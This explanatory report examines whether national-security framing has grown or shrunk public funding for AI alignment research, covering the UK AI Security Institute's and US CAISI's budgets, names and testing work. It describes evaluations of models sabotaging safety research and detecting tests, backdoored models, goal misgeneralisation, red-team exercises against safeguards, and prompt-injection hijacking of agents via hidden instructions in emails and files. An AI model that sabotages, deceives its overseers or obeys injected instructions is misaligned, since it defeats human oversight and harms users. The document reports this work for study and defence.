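# Has National Security Framing Grown or Shrunk Public Funding for AI Alignment Research?

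## What do alignment research, public funding and national security framing mean here?

Since about 2023, governments have paid for research on testing advanced AI systems and keeping them under human control. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute for this work. These are small government offices whose technical staff test the most capable models, usually by agreement with the companies that build them. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names and invoked national security when they did so.

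The American office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Security language has therefore accompanied both a fairly well-funded institute and a poorly funded one, which makes it harder to argue that such language reliably raises or reliably lowers funding for AI safety.

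- February 2025: the UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Fall 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An office with three names needs a single label, and CAISI will do.

### Alignment research, evaluation and security testing

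Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and oversight methods, which let people or other software check and correct an AI system's work. Official definitions are similar. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute described the field as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control.

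One of those 60 projects belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas. The researchers are trying to design a safer kind of system rather than measure how dangerous an existing product is.

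Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. They also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

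Security testing is the part of evaluation that checks whether a model helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or can itself be attacked. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated multi-step attacks and on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported continued improvement on the challenges and a significant jump on the multi-step attacks.

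The categories overlap. The sabotage study is an evaluation by method, but it tests whether a model pursues the goals people gave it, which is the central question of alignment, and inventing a good test for that is also alignment research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, extended the work to four newer Claude models. It used the original kind of test and also placed models in tasks where sabotage was already under way, to see whether they would continue it. Security testing overlaps with alignment research too. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden disposition to act against the user, and alignment researchers have long worked on finding hidden dispositions.

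Still, a good deal of security testing has little to do with alignment. A cyber evaluation measures what a model can do when a person asks it to attack something, which gives almost no information about what the model would do unasked. A government could multiply its spending on such tests without adding anything to alignment research, so a budget line marked "AI safety" or "AI security" shows very little about alignment funding until somebody examines the projects it covers. The AI Security Institute's posts from April and May 2026, all published under the "security" label, include a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the sabotage tests, and a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

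### The race frame and the threat frame

National security framing means justifying a policy by appealing to the nation's safety or power. Political scientists call the strong form securitization, or presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify unusual measures and priority. Officials use this framing for AI in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The race frame is the claim that a nation must lead in AI because a rival, usually China or the United States, may get there first. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with this claim: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The rest of the introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), compares the contest to the space race and promises economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem.

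The threat frame is the claim that AI systems themselves, or people misusing them, endanger the nation. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, used it in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Citing an international scientific report that Bengio led, Kyle asked Parliament to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as those from "malicious actors misusing AI models".

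These claims support different kinds of spending. If the danger is that China gets ahead, the natural things to buy are chips, power plants and faster research, and alignment work qualifies only insofar as it makes AI more useful. The White House argued that it does. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy database's copy of the full text, says that technologists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. It recommends a research program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave), under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. So framing AI as a race can lead to funding for alignment, though for a reason that has little to do with fear of the technology.

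The threat frame can mean worry about misuse, which leads most directly to security testing, or worry about the models themselves, which leads to alignment research. Kyle's statement includes both, but the specific dangers it lists are all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Officials also mix the frames, so anyone who sorts budgets by frame has to make judgment calls. Kyle closed by calling on democracies to keep their lead in AI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the American renaming, gives CAISI tasks that include testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessing the state of international AI competition, and securing US dominance of international standards. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and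 regulations" had for too long come "under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would stay secure by national security standards.

### How governments count the money

A U.S. budget figure may refer to any of several stages. The budget request is what the president asks for. An authorization is a law that permits spending, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation is the money Congress provides. Actual spending comes later, as an agency hires people and signs contracts, and can differ from the appropriation.

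News coverage often blurs these stages. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if both chambers had then passed the bill, CAISI would have needed a separate appropriation before it could spend more money.

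Funding routinely falls short from one stage to the next. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, found that Congress had funded many science agencies below the levels authorized by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (SCSP, 2024). The same analysis put federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year, against a target of $32 billion that the National Security Commission on AI had set three years earlier. That target is a somewhat doubtful yardstick, because it matches federal spending on biomedical research and because SCSP, which frames AI as a race, was itself arguing for more money. Both figures cover all AI research and don't count alignment separately.

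Britain plans spending further ahead, with the Treasury giving each department a settlement for several years in a Spending Review. Parliament votes on annual Estimates, which the government revises during the year in a Supplementary Estimate. The amount finally spent is called the outturn. UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published research budgets through 2029–30, including a line for the institute. But DSIT (2025) warned that the figures are a guide and may not match the outturn, and it kept the right to move money between years and away from programs that underspend or perform poorly.

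A department's figures can differ widely from one budget stage to the next. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British government departments, found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about eleven times the £66 million it allocated to UK AISI for the following year. For 2025–26, DSIT reported its day-to-day budget as about £400 million in the Spending Review and nearly £1.2 billion in the Supplementary Estimate. None of this shows that the institute itself received more or less than planned.

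In Britain and elsewhere, the public figure often comes from a program announcement, which is weaker evidence than any of these. For example, when UK AISI's grant fund, the Alignment Project, announced its first grants in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the money available at £27 million and promised that a second round would open that summer. The fund's website, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

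### Why the totals are uncertain

No government has a standard accounting code for alignment research. SCSP complained in 2024 that even AI research as a whole lacked standardized, timely and accurate reporting in the United States, where more than 200 research programs are spread across many agencies. Continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that fund agencies when Congress has not passed a budget, make it even harder to tell how much a particular program received.

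A keyword search cannot reliably identify alignment research. It would miss the Action Plan's passage on interpretability and control, which describes what most specialists would call alignment research without using the term. It would also count the plan's instruction to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Academic discipline is no more reliable, since the Alignment Project's grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives and information, and a Stanford team working on a training algorithm whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution.

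Some spending is secret. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order directed several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced AI. These agencies included the National Security Agency and CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The public may never learn how much the process costs.

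Other support is given in kind. The Alignment Project offers its grantees help from UK AISI's researchers, whose salaries are part of the institute's running costs, and Amazon's cloud division contributes free computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The value of a credit depends on whether it is counted at its list price or at what it costs the company to provide.

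Government funds can also include private money. Of the Alignment Project's £27 million, £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies also contributed, but the announcement doesn't give their amounts, so the public share is unknown. The partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two other British research funders, so adding up each body's own announcements could count the same money twice. Private gifts and double counting thus make a published total too high, while leaving out secret budgets and staff time makes it too low.

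### Amount, content, control and openness

The funding total is very uncertain and leaves out much that matters, so judging the effect of security framing requires four measures.

Amount is how much a government provides, at a stated budget stage and over a stated period.

Two terms describe what can happen to content, meaning what the money buys. Relabeling is giving existing work a new name without changing its substance or its funding. Displacement occurs when new money for one kind of research reduces another. The British renaming shows how hard these can be to detect from official statements. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", which would make the new name relabeling. The same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom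 of speech. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work had never centered on those subjects. Only a comparison of the institute's projects before and after the renaming could show whether its work changed. The newest American name, on its face, looks more like relabeling. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

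Control means who chooses the work and whom the researchers answer to. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. The officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

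Openness is whether other people can read the results. It matters especially for alignment research because a method for overseeing AI systems does the most good when every developer can use it. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

The measures can change independently, and a gain in one may even mean a loss in another. Critics told the Associated Press that White House supervision could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

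## Why would security language raise or lower funding?

Political scientists studied the effects of a government calling something a security matter long before anyone asked the question about AI. Ole Wæver coined the term securitization in 1993, and Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitization theorists expect an issue framed as a security matter to attract an outsized share of money and attention. The theory is much less specific about what the money will buy, and most of the disagreement about alignment funding starts with that question.

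### How an issue becomes a security matter

The process begins when a speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a political party, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, perhaps the state or its democracy. Once an audience accepts this claim, the speaker can justify exceptional measures, which might include emergency spending, secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. Without that acceptance, the speaker can't justify them, even if the danger is real.

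The scale of a harm doesn't determine whether it becomes a security priority. De Wilde and Andrej Zwitter pointed out that traffic accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Terrorism still topped the security agenda, and road deaths remained a matter for ordinary regulation.

Peter Kyle's statement on the AI Security Institute fits the pattern, since he was a minister telling Parliament that criminals and hostile actors could use AI to harm the British public. Public funding depends most on convincing whoever approves the budget. An American official could convince the press and the Pentagon but still get no money if Congress was unconvinced.

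The effect on funding also depends heavily on whether the speaker describes AI as a race between countries or as a threat in itself, since only fear of the models themselves leads directly to alignment research.

Later theorists, often associated with the "Paris School", added that security also works through the routine practices of bureaucracies. In a research program, these could include clearance forms and publication reviews, which can change who does the work without anyone declaring an emergency.

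### How security language could bring money in

Defense departments have a lot of money. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Just over half a percent of the 2024 request would fund CAISI for a year. But the request covered military AI in general, so it doesn't show how much, if any, was for alignment.

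Security language also appeals to both parties. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Biden administration invoked the race with China when it restricted chip exports. The Trump administration kept this framing but used it to argue for deregulation and for spreading American technology abroad. The writer Anatol Lieven has similarly argued that treating climate change as a security issue would bring in military officers, whom conservatives tend to respect.

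Urgency can loosen hiring rules, which matters because most of the experts work for companies. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, proposes that agencies give outside experts security clearances in advance and keep them on standby for a crisis. An agency seems unlikely to build such a reserve for an ordinary science program.

The working paper also gives the fullest recent version of the most ambitious argument for security funding, that armed forces need alignment for their own purposes. Withers and colleagues write that the main limit on military AI has been the models' capability, but that trust becomes the "binding constraint" as models improve. A model is more valuable for analyzing intelligence if it has access to more data, and for conducting cyber operations if it is connected to the open internet. Commanders will grant that access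 only if they are confident about what the model will do with it.

Armed forces already pay for reliability. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, but a neural network's behavior depends on as many as trillions of learned numbers, and they can't work out that behavior just by reading them.

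Misalignment, unlike weak performance, can get worse as a system becomes more capable. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets, for example, gets better at finding them. Testing may not reveal the fault. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right anyway. It had learned to go right, which during training looked exactly like learning to get the coin. War creates unfamiliar situations like this, and enemies try to create more of them. Military users also want a model to keep secrets and deceive adversaries when authorized, without carrying those habits elsewhere. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't teach it to do that.

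CNAS then argues that the state should pay for alignment research because companies, despite having commercial reasons to do it, are competing for market share and find it hard to divert people and computing power to problems that may come later. It asks the National Science Foundation, DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, to fund basic alignment research. AI Forge, a DARPA and National Science Foundation program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, is research of this kind. CNAS also asks CAISI to add alignment to its focus areas.

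Congress has already created duties that could lead to spending. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to form a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. However, an authorization provides no money, and a standard assessment need not test for misalignment.

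*Off Target* argues for what security agencies should want, and its list of requests suggests how much they still had to do in March 2026. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article is one of the sharper attacks on the race frame.

### How it could take money away

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early that race rhetoric could itself be harmful. They examined the risks of both the rhetoric and an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict.

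Each competitor divides its effort between getting ahead and making its technology safe, and the more it fears a rival, the riskier it seems to spend effort on safety. A competitor that overestimates its rival gives up safety for no benefit. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that Washington had misjudged China, which did not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, official plans concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the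 race was between American companies, with Chinese AGI as the justification.

The evidence for this is fairly good on China's published priorities but weaker on what its leaders may do next. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, though Transformer describes the wording as noncommittal. Military competition could also occur without a race to AGI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

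Race rhetoric can also steer public money toward AI capabilities. In 2017, the New Yorker reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Palantir and Scale AI, which pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, won large defense contracts in the same period, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. These sums, all reported by Transformer, show who gained from the race framing, but they don't show that alignment researchers lost anything, because the money might never have gone to them.

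Security language could also lower funding by weakening support for regulation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned on a campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who treat AI leadership as national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". If a government doesn't require safety tests, it has less reason to pay people who can design and check them.

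Even funding meant to prevent harm may not reach alignment research. Security agencies are used to dealing with enemies, but misalignment can arise in training with no enemy involved. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar narrowing in American policy, from concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China in particular. The effect on research may be smaller than this suggests, since CNAS points out that many of the same tools detect both models an adversary has tampered with and models that went wrong on their own.

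In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that arms-race talk lets AI companies lower the standard a military system has to meet. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Elected representatives and regulators would decide what risk was acceptable, and engineers would measure the risk.

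Safety engineers still work to numerical limits like these. At the strictest of the four standard "safety integrity levels", a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and at the loosest, once in ten. AI developers claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure or defining catastrophe. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". Developers borrow the engineers' vocabulary, including "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use), but drop the thresholds that gave it meaning.

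General tests of a model's capabilities then replace tests for a particular military job. Khlaaf and West observe that aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Secrecy makes the problem worse, because companies conceal how they build their models, the military classifies how it uses them, and academics without clearances can check neither. CAISI's halt to publication raises the same worry about secrecy at a civilian agency.

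Khlaaf and West would not count more alignment funding as a success. In their view, alignment deals with what a system intends, which is often speculative, while safety engineering deals with the harm a system does in a particular setting, whatever the cause. They hold "AI safety" organizations partly responsible for the lower standards and say the UK institute took an approach similar to Task Force Lima's.

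### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of security funding can reply that speed and caution are compatible. CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and argues that the advantage will go to whichever country can rely on the systems it deploys. Companies would also keep racing each other if officials stopped mentioning China, and they would still have reasons to underinvest in alignment.

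Khlaaf and West's own history offers some support here, because Starr's strict thresholds date from a real nuclear arms race, and that rivalry did not force standards down. They answer that public institutions set the nuclear thresholds, whereas AI companies now set their own. This shifts the argument from the security frame itself to who has control under it.

The two papers agree on testing more than their language suggests. *Off Target* warns that superficial evaluation could be counterproductive and calls for independent evaluators and test environments that closely reproduce military systems. It also proposes exercises in which testers act as a model working against its operators and look for ways past the safeguards. A targeting system that has learned the wrong targets is also a hazard by an engineer's definition. But the CNAS paper sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and includes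 no public process for choosing one, which are what Khlaaf and West most want.

Critics of the race frame give good reason to doubt that militaries will pay for trust. Chatham House (2023) warned that a race posture could turn ethical principles into a means of getting ahead rather than an end in themselves. Support for safety would then last only while safety seems to confer an advantage, and the Pentagon's strategy shows that officials can decide delay is the greater risk. A country might promise to be careful after it wins the race, but AI competition has no finish line, as a critique in Lawfare notes.

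*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2022 model of technology races in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. CNAS wants alignment research partly because it would remove an obstacle to deployment. A larger alignment budget could remove that obstacle, as CNAS hopes, and still increase the risk to the public.

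Some critics also deny that rivals have to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but Katzke (2025) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer restraint if each could be confident that the other would show it too. Methods for checking what a rival is building would then have security value, and a government could fund them on national security grounds without promising to win a race.

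### What each account predicts

None of these authors published a budget forecast, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. An increase in total spending on AI security would fit all three accounts, but they differ on alignment's share of the money, which projects get funded, and whether outsiders can check the results.

| | Security funds alignment (CNAS) | Race rhetoric crowds out safety (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Security weakens safety standards (Khlaaf and West) |
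|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | Alignment funding rises as defense and intelligence agencies add to civilian grants | Total AI spending rises while alignment's share shrinks | Spending on "AI safety" may rise, but not spending on conventional safety engineering |
| **Content** | Interpretability, control and tests for deception, as well as cyber and biological testing | Capability and rapid adoption; work that would delay deployment loses out | General capability tests in place of tests for a specific use against a numerical threshold |
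| **Control** | Agencies with their own alignment experts, checked by independent evaluators | Officials and companies with a stake in winning the race | AI companies and allied safety groups, which decide how much risk is acceptable |
| **Openness** | Basic research stays public; tests on military systems are secret | Less sharing of research and less cooperation with rival countries | Company secrecy and military classification together prevent outside checks |

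## How much has the US testing center received under each name?

Congress has never set aside more than $10 million a year for CAISI, either under its original name, the AI Safety Institute, or since the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The larger figures people cite are either requests and proposals or budgets that cover all AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

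The US federal fiscal year starts in October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

| Fiscal year | Name | Requested | Appropriated | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | AI Safety Institute | Nothing; the institute did not yet exist | Up to $10 million | First $5.7 million of a $10 million loan arrives |
| **2025** | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | A share of $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department | About $10 million | Last $4.3 million arrives; about $5 million of the loan to use |
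| **2026** | CAISI | No increase | Up to $10 million | About $5 million of the loan to use |
| **2027** | CAISSI | $27 million | No full-year money yet; a stopgap continues the 2026 rate | None scheduled |

Split by the dates each name was in use, these appropriations come to at most $17 million under the first name and $13 million under the second. The center took its third name at about the start of fiscal 2027, and the stopgap gives it roughly $2 million through December 11.

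The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, months after sending Congress its 2024 budget, but Congress still provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024. Biden's 2025 budget requested $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department, including the institute. Congress then funded the department with a full-year continuing resolution. The institute's funding was still about $10 million in mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

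The Trump administration's first full budget came out around the time of the renaming. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requests no increases. The administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programs by $125.5 million, or 17%, from their 2024 level, though it named AI as one of the priorities for the remaining money.

Congress rejected the administration's proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and passed the 2026 bill by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. But it left CAISI's funding ceiling at $10 million. The administration had requested no new money for CAISI, even though it had just given the office a national security mission.

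The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts it across fiscal 2025 and 2026, but the money seems to have arrived sooner. NIST's accounts record a transfer of $5.7 million in 2024 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and NIST still had all of it at the end of that year. A second transfer of $4.3 million followed in 2025. The transfers total exactly $10 million, so they are very probably the loan.

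CAISI also gets help that doesn't appear in its budget and has no published dollar value. NIST (2026) described a task force, chaired by CAISI, that draws on experts from the National Security Agency, the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Agreements with leading AI companies also give CAISI access to models before and after release.

### Why the published figures disagree

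For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both instructions from the explanatory statement, which Congress issues with a spending bill to tell agencies how to divide the money. The $55 million figure is the one most likely to mislead, because it is a minimum for the whole agency. CAISI's maximum was 18% of that amount, and NIST could have given it less.

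NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures, with $56 million for all AI work in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for CAISI. IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million because it adds half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation. All of these figures can be right, but comparing one year's $10 million with another year's $15 million would show growth that didn't happen.

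The 2027 request appears as both $27 million and $28 million. In its budget submission, NIST adds a $16 million program increase to the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows CAISI growing by $17 million, to $28 million. The difference is probably due to inflation. NIST planned to raise its whole AI budget by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, and $947,000 of that increase was an adjustment for rising costs. The CAISI increase in the slides appears to include the full $17 million, while the one in the submission includes only the $16 million in new program money.

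In fiscal 2025, NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI. It expected to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, by using money left over from earlier years. NIST doesn't break these commitments down by office, so CAISI's spending could have risen or fallen in a year when its appropriation stayed flat.

### Where the 2027 money stands

Congress had not enacted a full-year budget for NIST by early December 2026. On September 1, the House cleared a stopgap that funds the government through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The stopgap continues existing funding levels (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he expected another stopgap lasting until February or March.

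For now, CAISI is funded at the 2026 rate, without the loan. If NIST used up the loan on schedule, the center began fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than it had the year before. Any money carried over would make the drop smaller.

The House has proposed a smaller increase than the administration wanted. In its report on the 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provided up to $15 million for CAISI, compared with $25 million for forensic science research at NIST. The committee also told NIST to use part of CAISI's $15 million for grants on the security of AI chips and on verifying their location, which can help detect chips smuggled abroad in violation of American export controls. The committee didn't specify an amount for the grants, but they would leave less than $5 million of the increase for testing models.

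The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. A separate House bill to authorize the center would only permit spending, so it would not determine how much the center receives.

### A larger share of a smaller budget

Gates and Szakal's slides show that the administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. But the same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programs, which includes CAISI's, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

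- Fiscal 2026: $11.0 million ÷ $843.9 million = 1.3%
- Fiscal 2027 request: $28.0 million ÷ $729.2 million = 3.8%

CAISI's share of the laboratory budget would nearly triple, while the total would shrink by $114.7 million. Part of that rise comes from the smaller total, because CAISI's share would have grown to 1.5% even if its funding had stayed at $11 million. The rest of the laboratory budget would fall by about $132 million, or 16%.

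AI was the only program at NIST for which the administration sought an increase. The largest cut to a laboratory program, $52.9 million, was to fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, which is NIST's oldest job. Fire research, the neutron research center and advanced manufacturing were among the programs with smaller cuts. The $16 million increase for AI accounts for at most a ninth of the $145 million in laboratory cuts, so it would be a stretch to say that AI displaced the other programs. The administration was shrinking NIST anyway, and none of the listed cuts was to alignment research.

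NIST justifies its spending on AI, quantum science and biotechnology in a single chapter, which describes the United States as "in a battle for global leadership" in all three and ties them to national security. The administration requested 28% more for AI than in NIST's adjusted 2026 budget, but 32% less for quantum science and 35% less for biotechnology. Its request would also have cut $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy, which have an obvious connection to security. The security language can't have determined the amounts, because it accompanied both the increase for AI and the cuts to quantum science and biotechnology.

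The House had similar priorities but chose differently, keeping quantum science at no less than its 2026 level and giving CAISI a little over half of what the administration had requested. At the full $15 million, the center would have about 2% of the House's laboratory budget, which was slightly smaller than the president's.

### What the money was for

The justification for the center has changed more than its appropriation. Biden's 2025 budget described an institute that would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating and reducing dangerous capabilities. The Technology Modernization Fund award, also made before the renaming, was for assessing models' "dual-use capabilities" (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. The institute's work therefore already included testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks before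 "safety" was removed from its name.

In a June 2025 statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept those tests and added studying foreign systems and America's position against its rivals. He also presented CAISI as opposed to regulation, in a way the earlier documents had not.

By the 2027 request, commercial competition had moved to the front. NIST wrote that the increase would speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Cyber, chemical and biological threats come next, together with Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. NIST divided the money into two parts:

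- $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find their capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats.
- $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

Neither part mentions alignment, interpretability or human control of AI. The hiring plan is slightly less clear, because five of the 34 new positions are for AI research scientists, who could work on almost anything. Another five are for AI evaluation scientists, and two are for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries and benefits would have taken about $5.1 million of the increase and research contracts about $3 million. Only $829,000 would have gone to grants, which governments usually use to support university researchers, so even the full request would have provided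 little support for alignment research outside the agency.

NIST chose a single measure of success, the number of evaluation reports it publishes. It promised eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029 with the funding increase, compared with four and five without it. NIST has since stopped publishing them, so Congress no longer has the only measure it was given for judging the spending.

### What CAISI tests

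In March 2026 NIST presented CAISI's testing work under four headings.

| CAISI's heading | What it tests | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics | General evaluation |
| **National security** | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities with harmful uses | Security testing |
| **Chinese frontier models** | DeepSeek's models, including whether they repeat Communist Party narratives | Study of a rival's AI, overlapping with security testing |
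| **Agent security** | Whether attackers can take control of AI agents | Security testing |

Two of the four headings are on security testing, one is on China, and none is on alignment. NIST didn't attach money or staff to the headings, so counting them could be a poor guide to how CAISI's staff spend their time.

The work on agents shows what security testing involves. An AI agent reads emails and files to carry out a task, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in them that the agent follows instead of its user's. To study this safely, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first experiments in January 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

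CAISI later automated the attacks with an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps the most effective and varies them to produce better ones. CAISI then measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, which can make a model look safer than it would be against an opponent who adapts.

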